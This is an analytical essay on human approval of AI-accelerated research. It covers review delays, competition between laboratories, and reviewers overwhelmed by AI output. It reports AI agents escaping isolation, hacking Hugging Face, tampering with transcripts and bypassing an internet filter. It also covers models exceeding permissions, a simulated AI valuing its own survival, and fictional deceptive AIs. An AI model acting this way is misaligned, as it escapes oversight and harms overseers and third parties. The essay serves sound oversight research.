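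A laboratory can keep the new model switched off during the review and carry on with the old one. Suppose the old model makes research 40 times faster and the new one 50 times faster. During a two-week review, the laboratory makes 80 weeks of ordinary progress instead of 100, a loss of a fifth. The approval can still be binding, because nobody uses the new model until someone approves it. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview was close to this arrangement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes that review as an important but overlooked detail.

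The old model might become less useful if the wait is long. Ord gives the example of an AI that repeatedly redesigns its scaffold (the software around the model) without changing the model itself. He expects some gains but thinks they would soon run out.

Alternatively, the laboratory can use the new model while people review it. This non-blocking review adds no delay, but at a multiplier of 50, the unapproved model would make about 100 weeks of ordinary progress during a two-week review. The reviewers could then only ask the laboratory to undo what had already happened. Engineers can reverse a change to the code, but they can't recover stolen weights, and they would have to distrust any successor the model had helped to train. Non-blocking review is therefore reasonable for reversible mistakes, but for the internal deployment of a model that might be misaligned, it fails the test that work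 should stop while a request is pending.

Reviewers can also start before the model is finished. If they do half of a two-week review during development, the review delays the laboratory by only one week, and the speed-up rises from 18 to 26. They then have to check that late changes haven't made the early evidence obsolete. Development lasts only a week at this speed, so even a longer review can't overlap with it by much more than that.

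The effect of an approval also depends on whether anything else is slow. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far slow processes such as training runs would hold back progress. If 13 of the 52 weeks are a training run that AI can't shorten, the speed-up is only 3.8 without any approval, and a two-week approval reduces it to 3.4. The same approval cuts a speed-up of 50 to 18, so approvals slow research much only after a laboratory has removed most of its other waits.

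### How often does the laboratory have to ask?

A rule could also require several approvals per generation. If a generation needs n approvals one after another, g in the formula becomes n times g. A hundred one-hour approvals, with work stopped for each, would reduce the speed-up from 50 to 32. A hundred one-day approvals would reduce it to 4.3. A hundred reviewers working at the same time would cut that delay to about a day, but only if no change depended on another.

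Faster research also produces more generations to approve. At human speed, reviewers who spend two weeks on each generation are busy for about two weeks a year. At a multiplier of 50, even if research stopped during each review, they would review about 17 generations a year and be busy for 34 weeks.

Over a whole takeoff, the number of approvals can matter more than their length. In *Takeoff Forecast*, the median times for the three steps to superintelligence add up to about 118 years of human-only work, or about nine months with AI. If a government required a two-week approval before each step, the approvals would add six weeks. Requiring the same approval for every year's worth of human research would mean 118 approvals and add about four and a half years.

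A company that loses time to each approval has a reason to ask less often. Suppose it puts five years of human-speed research into each generation instead of one. At a multiplier of 50, the work takes 5.2 weeks, and with a two-week approval the speed-up is 36 instead of 18. *The Novelty Bottleneck* mentions a similar answer to Amdahl's law, known as Gustafson's law, which is that people can use additional processors to do more in the same time, not just to finish a fixed job sooner.

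The reviewers then have to judge a much larger jump between models. Ord lists such jumps among the dangers of self-improving AI because they give society less chance to learn from the problems of moderately powerful models. Requiring approval for each "new model" would encourage these jumps. Requiring it after a set increase in measured capability would be better, although companies and regulators would then argue about the measurement.

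Regulators also can't tell how much an approval will slow research unless they know how long a generation takes. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for a model's initial training and its later training on tasks with checkable answers.

### Can AI shorten the review?

If AI makes the review k times faster, the last term of the formula becomes g/k. Cutting a two-week approval to two days would raise the speed-up from 18 to about 41. If AI sped up the review as much as it sped up the research, the approval would no longer reduce the speed-up.

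*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) estimates that the most capable AI it considers could make the publication process, including peer review, up to about 100 times faster if journals and reviewers adapt too. At that rate, a two-week review would take less than three and a half hours. This is an upper limit for academic publishing, where a mistaken approval usually does less harm than approving a dangerous model in a safety review.

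How much a required approval slows research depends on which part of the review gets faster. AIs could run tests, search logs and reproduce experiments in a few hours, leaving people several days to question the results and decide. If the AIs took a day to finish the tests and people took three more to decide, approval would take four days and the speed-up would be about 34-fold. People could still refuse on the merits if they could check the AIs' evidence, but it would no longer be a human approval if AIs also made the decision.

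Reviewers can also save time by not repeating checks that are still valid. Wang illustrates this with an invented project that takes 100 units of time: 20 for design, 70 for checking and 10 for coordination. Making the design tool 20 times faster reduces the total to 81. If the engineers also need to repeat only a quarter of the checks, the total falls to 32.5, including 4 units for keeping track of which results still hold. But Wang warns that a one-line edit can invalidate nearly everything. Retraining an AI is probably more likely to do this than an ordinary software update, because it can change the model's behaviour in areas nobody meant to touch.

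### A thousand changes a day

So far, the reviewers have had time for each request. If AIs instead propose 1,000 code changes a day and the reviewers can properly check 200, the backlog grows by 800 a day. After 30 days it contains 24,000 changes, or 120 days of work, so a change that arrives then waits about four months. No fixed g describes this delay, because the wait grows every day.

Wang gives a simple condition for avoiding such a queue. The number of changes submitted each day, multiplied by the fraction of a day one reviewer needs for each and divided by the number of reviewers, must stay below 1. In this example it is 5. The laboratory could hire until it has more than five times as many reviewers, if enough people with the right skills exist. Otherwise it must review fewer changes or spend less time on each.

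The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the constraint inside Anthropic, which calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. GitHub, the site where much of the world's software is developed, received about a billion code commits in all of 2025 and was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026.

Research agents can also produce work faster than people can review it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes agents that took a few weeks to produce notes, drafts, proofs and code that people would need an estimated several months to review. It also cites a survey of 637 American and British scientists, in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

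Reviewers with too much to check can respond in several ways, and only some of these keep the approval binding:

- *Sampling.* If they pick 200 changes at random and let the other 800 through, they have removed the approval for those 800. They would still probably notice a common problem: if ten of the day's changes were bad in the same way, there would be about an 89% chance of seeing at least one. But a single bad change would get past them four times out of five. Sampling works best when one bad result stops everything until someone has investigated.
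- *Batching.* They can approve changes in groups of 50. This doesn't reduce the reading, so it helps only if they can test the combined effect. Refusing also becomes more expensive, because one bad change holds up 49 good ones. The approval can stay binding if the reviewers are willing to send back the whole group, or if they can easily find and remove the bad change.
- *Delegating.* HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Anthropic runs an automated Claude reviewer on all proposed code changes. If people still decide on every change afterwards, they keep their approval but may not save much time. If the AI's decision is final, the human approval is gone for those changes, although the AI may be a good reviewer. Wang points out that several AIs aren't necessarily independent judges, since they may share training data or rely on the same mistaken specification.
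- *Hurrying.* Ten people who each work eight hours can spend 24 minutes on each of 200 changes, or just under five minutes on each of 1,000. Five minutes may be enough for a corrected spelling mistake. For a change to the training code it would often make the approval nominal.
- *Slowing the work.* The laboratory can accept only as many changes as people can review. This keeps every approval binding, but up to four fifths of the proposed changes never go in.

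Under the last option, if AIs propose 1,000 changes and submit the 200 they expect to be most useful, the laboratory may lose much less than four fifths of the benefit. Wang recommends that an overloaded checking stage should be able to slow the stages that feed it, and that low-resource filters should select what goes to the more resource-intensive checks.

Such a filter is safer than letting an AI approve the remaining 800, because nothing enters the codebase without human approval. Its mistakes may discard a good change or waste a reviewer's time. Wang adds that a filter must never quietly replace a mandatory final check. The system that proposes a change must also be unable to weaken the tests or turn an inconclusive result into a pass.

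Some programmers already limit submissions. The essay *the final bottleneck* describes Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes proposed changes unless they come from trusted people, and sometimes stops accepting any for a while. The essay also discusses what happens if coding keeps getting faster, and suggests that when a machine writes the code, a machine should review it before a person does. A volunteer project can stop accepting changes for a week without losing much, but an AI company whose research ran at 50 times the ordinary speed would lose about a year of ordinary progress.

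### When a short approval has a large effect

Refusals can add delay beyond the time the review takes. Suppose reviewers spend one day on each generation and send back one in four, and each repair takes four weeks because people need to understand the problem themselves. Repairs then add an average of one week per generation, and the speed-up falls from 44 times to about 24 times. If AI could do each repair 50 times faster, refusals would add very little time. A one-day approval that sometimes leads to a refusal can have more effect than a two-week one that never does, because it changes which models the laboratory uses.

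Short approvals also matter more when the work around them is very fast, when many must happen in sequence, and when the laboratory has no good older model to use while it waits. If research were running at 50 times its ordinary speed, a two-week stop like OpenAI's pause in August 2026 would prevent nearly two years' worth of ordinary progress if it covered all research.

At a multiplier of 2, a two-week approval for each year's work reduces the speed-up only from 2 to 1.93. A company that introduces the requirement at this stage loses little speed and can learn how to run the review before each day of waiting holds up much more research. The temptation to drop the requirement would grow with the multiplier, so a promise made while approval barely slows research is weak evidence that the company will keep the requirement later.

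A laboratory with a multiplier of 50 might say that its two-week approvals barely slow its research. That could be true of a binding approval, for instance if training runs still take months or the previous model is nearly as good as the new one. It would also be true if the new model had been doing research since the first day of the review, so an outsider should ask which model the laboratory uses for research during the review.

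## Do leaders give up approvals when a rival is close?

AI companies sometimes stop work even when rivals are close behind. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in 2026, though mostly after something had gone wrong, for a few weeks, and on terms they set themselves. Players in simulations show less restraint. In 43 games of one exercise, no team held back a finished system because it might be unsafe.

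### The argument from competition

The argument that leaders will give up their approvals during a takeoff has four premises: a rival is close, waiting for approval takes time, the evidence of danger is ambiguous, and leaders care more about losing the lead than about the risk. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's leaders reason roughly this way when they keep Agent-4 running with DeepCent two months behind.

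*Catastrophe through Chaos*, a scenario essay, applies similar reasoning to a whole society. Every actor behaves plausibly, given their incentives, uncertainty and time pressure, but society still fails to coordinate. The essay assumes that developers can align AI well enough to gain a major strategic advantage from it, but don't know how to align a superintelligence reliably. This makes approval decisions awkward, because the model under review works well and the danger comes from what it will help to build.

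The first premise is easy to accept at present. The AI Futures Project put two American rivals only a month behind OpenBrain in its scenario because, at the start of 2026, several companies seemed to be competing for the lead.

The second premise depends on how long the approval takes. Suppose a leading company and its rival both do a year's worth of ordinary research in about a week. The leader is a month ahead but stops for approval after each week of research, while the rival never stops. The rival needs about eight months to catch up if each approval takes one day, but only about six and a half weeks if each takes two weeks. The median times in *Takeoff Forecast* add up to about nine months for the whole takeoff, so a company could keep one-day approvals through most of it and still be ahead. A close rival is therefore a reason to drop or speed up slow approvals, but not to drop all approvals.

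Even if all four premises hold, leaders could keep the safety committee, listen to its objections and say yes every time. This would cause little delay if the work continued during the meetings, and it would look better than closing the committee. So the argument gives at least as much reason to expect nominal approvals as removed ones.

### Players who could have waited

Much of the evidence on the fourth premise comes from Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about a race to build advanced AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe what three of them saw while running 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours, between September 2020 and July 2024.

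Two of the four teams play governments, normally the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft or Tencent. Each turn covers about two years. In a turn, a team chooses up to two political actions and divides its research capacity among projects, and it can keep either choice secret. Research moves the teams up a technology tree that ends with "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys such a system faces a safety check, which usually involves rolling dice.

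In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the choice of waiting, but no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns. Many players already knew the arguments about AI risk, so ignorance alone doesn't explain this. Players in the role of company leaders had often spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was. Their companies then cut corners near the end, and either ignored safety research until the last moment or tried to get governments to pay for it.

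Players did sometimes stop at an earlier stage. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that pausing development before anyone reached the top of the tree, to allow time for safety checks, frequently led to better outcomes and often prevented a catastrophe. They add that such caution is perhaps less realistic. One likely reason players stopped earlier rather than later is that each team loses only some progress in an early pause, when no team is yet about to win the prize it has worked for all game. If so, leaders are more likely to refuse a training run than to refuse the use of a model they have already trained.

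Agreements to slow down were rare, and players often broke them. After the teams signed a treaty, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply. Cheating was harder if the teams had put more work into verification, but usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated anyway. In one example, the Microsoft team signs a treaty not to advance AI capabilities until all the safety research is complete, then secretly advances them anyway. Players in the game therefore had some reason to fear that a rival would ignore a joint pause.

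A close rival can also make it dangerous for the leader to keep going. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to prevent it from deploying its system. Most of these attacks were cyberattacks or conventional military action, but players used nuclear weapons in a few games. A leader who expects an attack therefore has a selfish reason to slow down or make a deal. People who argue that competition keeps leaders from slowing down usually consider only the danger of falling behind. Players often started negotiating near the end, but by then they had so little time that they usually failed to find terms both governments could accept.

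Losing the lead wasn't always a disaster either. Players in the role of the Chinese government tended to take alignment seriously, and when China won the race, the teams had often reduced the safety risks as far as they could. However, most of the players were Western, were less comfortable portraying Chinese leaders, and may not have portrayed them accurately. The facilitators, who live in Britain and the United States, say they have become more willing over the years to accept a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement protects the autonomy of Western countries, and would much prefer that to a global catastrophe. A President who shared this view would find a refusal much easier to bear.

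Several teams often reached the top of the tree in the same turn. Each then faced its own safety check, and a single failure was enough to cause a bad ending. A company that refuses to deploy can therefore reduce the danger even if a rival goes ahead, contrary to a common defence of racing. As an invented example, suppose each of two companies has a system with an independent 20% chance of being unsafe. If both deploy, the chance that at least one deployed system is unsafe is 36%. If one waits, it is 20%. Waiting removes almost half of the danger, but the company that waits bears all the disadvantages while everyone else shares the benefit.

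### Do players behave like real leaders?

Players risk nothing when they deploy a dangerous system, which probably makes them bolder than a chief executive would be. The length of the game has a similar effect. Teams often reach the top of the tree on the final turn, so a team that waits misses the prize and has no later turn to benefit from its caution. A real company that delayed a model by two months would still exist afterwards.

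The rules also favour a race. Teams have victory conditions, and the designers deliberately made companies race ahead unless governments act early. They also made technical progress faster than they expected it to be, though they say this rate later proved surprisingly accurate. The game is therefore more useful for showing how a race tends to develop than for estimating how likely one is.

The players weren't typical either. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and five took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common. Such players might be expected to delay more often than real executives, which makes it more striking that none did. But they were trying to act as they thought an executive would, so their choices may only show that they believed executives always deploy.

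The records are also thin, because facilitators filled in a report form after only 17 of the 43 games. For the rest, Gruetzemacher and colleagues relied mainly on memory, though they would probably have remembered a team that refused to deploy. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided many of its outcomes on the spot and are among the paper's authors. They acknowledge that all this could bias their account. They also left out games that used a newer "policy tree", based on recent research into how governments might regulate advanced AI. Players in those games might have refused to deploy more often because they had better rules to choose from.

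AI Futures Project's exercises are less uniform. The 25 or so behind *AI 2027* helped its writers develop a story, so they are more useful as examples than as statistics. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes one of the project's exercises from the point of view of the player who played the AI. About a dozen people took part, with roles including the President and a White House chief of staff, and one man represented everyone working on AI safety. Each half-hour round stood for a few months, and AI improved at the pace given in *AI 2027*.

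A dice roll set the AI's goals. Adler, who played the AI, got one that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing what was right for humanity. The other players couldn't see those goals and had to decide how far to trust the AI, which is much closer to a real approval than a safety check after deployment is. The format's obvious weakness, as Adler points out, is that he isn't a superintelligence, and a real one would have better plans. Half an hour is also very little time for a President to work through several months of decisions. People who need longer to think will tend to leave things as they are, which in a takeoff means the AI keeps working.

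One participant has described two of the group's exercises that show how much depends on which country refuses to race. In the first, the American government was much more worried and competent than the players expected a real one to be. It led an international pause, and humans won easily. China had a strong reason to accept almost any terms, because the United States could have gone on to win the race if China had rejected a deal. In the second, China was the worried and competent power, everyone else behaved as expected, and the AIs won easily. China had little to offer the country in the lead, and couldn't even persuade partners such as Brazil to support it.

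A leader's refusal therefore seems to matter much more than a follower's. But neither exercise shows how often leaders refuse, because the organisers told the players beforehand which government would be cautious. Governments are usually slow in Intelligence Rising, but Kokotajlo has said that they quite often react competently in his group's exercises. In one of those exercises, even the AIs refused to keep improving themselves, because they were all misaligned and doubted that they could control their successors.

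### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers who were closer to the real decisions. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or for non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

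A professor among them predicted that once AI could carry out the whole research cycle, humans would be the bottleneck and "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means". He was talking about people who do research, and he added later that companies wouldn't need so many of them. He may also expect executives to give up their power to refuse, but the quotation doesn't show whether he does.

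The interviews give clearer evidence about secrecy. Twenty researchers gave a clear answer when Field and colleagues asked whether companies would release an AI that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep it for internal use and four expected a public release. The other six thought it would depend on things like the company's culture or what the government did. (The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for those who expect companies to reserve such systems increasingly for themselves or for governments.)

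The most common reason, given in 12 interviews, was that a release would help competitors. Competition could therefore lead a company to avoid outside review even if it had plenty of time for one. OpenBrain avoids outside review when it keeps Agent-3 from the UK institute.

Ten interviewees mentioned limited computing power. One of them suggested that $100,000 of computing might do as much AI research as $1 million in salaries. On his figures, each day a model sits idle awaiting internal approval wastes research worth ten times the cost of the computing. A delay to a public release might be easier to accept, because the company could use the same chips for research in the meantime. Approvals of internal use matter more in a takeoff than approvals of releases, but they would then face more pressure.

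Other researchers thought money would push companies the other way. The founder of a start-up said that people overestimate how much companies will keep secret, because companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue, and because holding a model back is expensive. If he is right, companies will release more models publicly, which would create more opportunities for outside review but also put more pressure on reviewers to say yes.

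The researchers disagreed about "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from companies or governments. One well-known red line, from a statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing, is that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval". Some objections concerned enforcement. A researcher at a leading company said verifying that everyone was complying would be a nightmare, and others thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance.

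A forecasting researcher raised a problem that supports the third premise, about ambiguous evidence. The more precise a red line is, the less it relates to the danger people worry about. A company can say exactly when a model passes a test score, but the score may not show that an intelligence explosion is near. A rule about "autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger better, but people can dispute whether a model has reached that point, so leaders who want to continue can say that the evidence is inconclusive.

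A former employee of a leading company described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A simple rule will sometimes stop a harmless model, but it might help during a race because a lobbyist or a frightened executive will find it harder to argue their way past it. Other interviewees preferred reporting requirements, partly because they expected any limit set today to look silly later. Reports would give outsiders better evidence but no power to refuse anything.

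Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers but did not choose them at random, so the counts don't represent the whole profession. The first author alone identified the themes in the transcripts, and Claude, an AI, sorted the answers into categories. The interviews took place before the incidents of 2026. One employee of a leading company said he was impressed that its leaders were aware of the dangers and talked about them openly. At that time, few people outside such companies had seen how their leaders acted when one of their own models got out of control.

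### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. Of the companies' own actions, this one most strongly supports the competition argument. Anthropic can still choose to pause when a rival is close, but it no longer promises to.

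OpenAI faced that situation in the summer. Chan and colleagues report that roughly 1,200 of its internal agents were meant to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Instead, they coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their actions. OpenAI's two-week training pause in August followed this attack.

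The hold on OpenAI's largest planned run is a better example of a binding approval than the pause, because the run had to wait for the company's new requirements. OpenAI withheld permission before the run began, though it took an attack on another company to make it do so.

Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports. Its February policy didn't require the pause, so in August Anthropic was more cautious than it had promised to be.

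OpenAI stopped again in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that it did so after an agent in a training run got past an internet filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run and said it would also pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would not resume until it was confident in additional safeguards, and it gave no date.

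The clearest refusal of the year came a few days later. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), says that OpenAI gave up its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. OpenAI presumably wanted to sell the model, but withheld it because of the test results.

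| Decision in 2026 | Who decided | What led to it | How long it lasted | In advance or in reaction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February: drop the pledge to pause | Anthropic | Concern about losing ground to competitors | Standing policy | Neither; it weakened a promise to refuse |
| August: pause training of models intended for deployment | OpenAI | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks | Reaction |
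| August: hold the largest planned training run | OpenAI | The same attack and new security requirements | Until 28 August | In advance of the run, but after the attack |
| August: pause higher-risk training environments | Anthropic | Apparently the break-ins during its own tests | Several weeks | Reaction |
| September: pause training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | OpenAI | An agent that got past an internet filter | Until OpenAI is confident in new safeguards | Reaction |
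| September: shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Results of internal tests | No new release date reported | In advance |

The company whose work was at stake made every decision in the table. OpenAI could have ended its August pause after three days, and no outside body could have extended it to three months.

### Who else could refuse?

The White House accord of 29 September 2026, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed alongside President Trump, is voluntary and has no legal force. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor could give a company's leaders better evidence, but the leaders would still decide what to do about a bad report.

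The European Commission has a stronger power under the EU's AI Act. It can ask a company to restrict the availability of a general-purpose model in Europe, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a company that doesn't comply. This could make a refusal binding for a public release. The power is poorly suited to a model that a company uses only for its own research, because there may be nothing on the European market to withdraw. Chan and colleagues found a similar gap in reporting rules.

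In principle, the American government could intervene at any time. In seven of the interviews by Field and colleagues, interviewees said government action might stop companies from keeping research AIs to themselves, and one interviewee expected the FBI to raid a company that tried. Governments seem less decisive in the games. In Intelligence Rising, officials mostly react to problems caused by the previous generation of AI while companies build the next one, and governments that act firmly at the start sometimes lose interest later.

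Even when the companies partner with the American government, they often keep the final decision about deployment while the government provides military protection. Players very rarely invoke the Defense Production Act, the law that the President in *AI 2027* uses to take over rival companies' computing power. By late in the game, the companies usually have enough money and influence to avoid it.

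Axios reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether, given the arms race, the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know. His answer suggests that American companies can't count on the government to decide for them whether to pause.

### Late, briefly and by their own choice

In 2026, OpenAI gave up weeks of training and a product launch even though a rival was close behind. This disproves the strongest form of the competition argument, that no leader will ever stop when a rival is close. It also contradicts executives who say that competition leaves them no choice.

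It is less clear that leaders would stop when the evidence of danger is ambiguous, as the argument assumes. The evidence was clear when OpenAI's agents broke into another company, so the pauses that followed show what leaders do when the third premise is false. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, OpenBrain's leaders have only suspicious signs when they decide to keep Agent-4, and the teams in Intelligence Rising face only a risk that they can't rule out.

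The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra's release is the main evidence that leaders will also act on warnings. The report of the cancellation doesn't suggest that the model had harmed anyone outside OpenAI. But a company that cancels a public release can still use the model for research, and the pressure to keep using it internally may be stronger than the pressure to release it. Cancelling the release also didn't leave OpenAI without a product, because it still had an earlier version of Astra to sell.

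Outsiders know about these stops because companies announced them or journalists found out. Executives may have quietly refused to approve other models, in which case the public record makes them look less cautious than they are. They may also have approved models over their staff's objections, which they would have even less reason to publicise.

On balance, the record suggests that leaders will stop after a serious and visible incident, for as long as they think they can. That would be enough for many kinds of accident, but not for an AI that hides its goals until it has spread beyond the company, as Agent-4 does in the story of the three rivals, because a pause in training doesn't bring back a stolen copy.

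## Can people still check work they cannot follow?

People can check some of the results of work they can't follow. For example, someone who hasn't read a line of a new training program can still measure whether it trains models faster. The measurement doesn't show whether the program also does something nobody asked for, which would often be the more important question during a takeoff. A reviewer who approves the program in good faith because of the measurement would also have approved a sabotaged version that trained models just as fast.

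### How approval becomes nominal without anyone abolishing it

The simplest reason checking fails is that there is too much to read. Reviewers who have a backlog like the one described earlier, and don't want to hold everyone up, start to approve changes they have only skimmed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything that experts can't understand. It quotes an Anthropic employee who has days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, writes that he barely looks at raw code now. These are people whose approval is supposed to count, but their remarks don't show how common the problem is.

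Reviewers may also have the time to check work but lack the skill, and using AI may reduce that skill. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learned a new programming library. Using AI impaired their understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and on average it didn't make them much faster. Chan and colleagues warn of a similar effect across AI research, where people who do less of the work could lose both the opportunities and the expertise they need to find problems.

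When reviewers can't read the work themselves, they usually ask an AI to explain it. An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name roon wrote that staff have "really no choice" but to have a second copy of the Astra model read what the first one produced. He thought people were still reading the code one or two model generations earlier. The second copy may catch careless mistakes, but it isn't an independent check. Relying on an AI's explanation can weaken an approval even without deception like Agent-5's in *AI 2027*, because a summary leaves out whatever the AI treated as unimportant and the reviewer never learns what that was.

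Past success makes it feel reasonable to approve work that reviewers cannot follow. Suppose an AI has made 300 requests and all of them have turned out well. If 1% of its requests were bad, it would have only about a 5% chance of such a run, so the record is fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 1%. But if the AI makes 1,000 requests a day, even a rate of 0.9% would mean about nine bad ones every day. The record is also much weaker evidence about kinds of request the AI hasn't made before. And trust can reinforce itself, because a reviewer who reads less finds fewer bad requests, which makes the record look even better.

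### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed measurements of overloaded reviewers come from an ordinary software company, not an AI developer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized firm whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output by merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that have been added to the shared code.

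The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By the end of the period, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests. To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. They are more confident that AI raised output than they are about the exact amount, because developers chose when to start using it.

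The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the average number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
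| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |

For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it now handled about 310. By a rough calculation from these figures, people commented on about 65 of the 310, up from 39 of the 100. But the number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines.

The table shows much more about how many changes people reviewed than about how closely they read them. A written comment is good evidence that someone read at least part of a change, but people may also have read changes without commenting. Good code gives a careful reviewer little to say, and an AI reviewer may already have pointed out the small mistakes that people used to mention. The data don't record how long anyone spent reading or what they understood.

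The quality figures are also inconclusive. The share of pull requests that merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%. As He and colleagues point out, this is weak evidence of quality once review has become more lenient or automatic, since an inattentive reviewer also merges changes. Reverts, in which developers undo a merged change, are more informative because careless review should lead to more of them, but their share fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

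This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but a revert happens only after someone notices a problem. People notice when code crashes the product, but code that works as expected while weakening a security check may stay in place for years. Reverts therefore provide the least evidence about the faults that would matter most in a takeoff.

Reviewers at the company seem to have taken AI-written changes seriously when they looked at them, but there were too many for them to look at them all. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. They were also no less likely to have a human reviewer. Late in the study, the company began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review. This dealt with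 part of the overload by removing human approvals, which is at least more visible than letting them become nominal.

### Reviews in open-source projects

Bodkin and colleagues looked for the same pattern in public code. They analysed between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. The rate would fall by roughly this much if reviewers wrote as many comments as before on nearly three times as much code.

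The share of changes reviewed held up better. People formally reviewed about 80% of changes without traces of AI use throughout the period, and the typical gap for AI-assisted changes was about eight percentage points. The gap disappears if each contributor counts equally, so a few very active contributors may account for it. But human reviewers looked at fewer than 30% of changes from 42 accounts that used automation tools to submit hundreds per quarter, down from about half in early 2024.

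Other studies of open-source projects are more mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that changes written by four of the five AI agents studied receive more comments on average than human-written ones, even though projects merge them faster. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), by contrast, most changes that people made together with AI closed without any explicit review. About two thirds of these came from contributors who didn't own the code they were changing. Projects approved changes faster and with less scrutiny when the contributor had little ownership of the code than when the contributor was a core member. When people worked without AI, non-owners waited longer.

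*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the median project's rate of merging without review was near zero in every month, for both human and AI authors. Projects that do skip reviews appear to choose which changes to review based on perceived risk. Among AI-written changes, they merge 25% of bug fixes without review, 41% of reorganisations of existing code, and 69% of changes to tests.

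Choosing by risk is sensible, and it shows that reviewers with too much to read can still be careful about some of it. But the high figure for tests is a concern, even though tests aren't part of the product, because reviewers who don't read all the code rely on automated tests to find faults. A mistake in a test can let through faults in many later changes. If AI writes both the code and the tests, a project has little independent evidence that either is correct.

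### What supervision means at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI developers publish less about how carefully people review work than about how much of it AI does. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index of how much work AI does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI working with no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads" the task, doing most of it from a high-level request. Claude led 26% of the measured research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none was at AL5.

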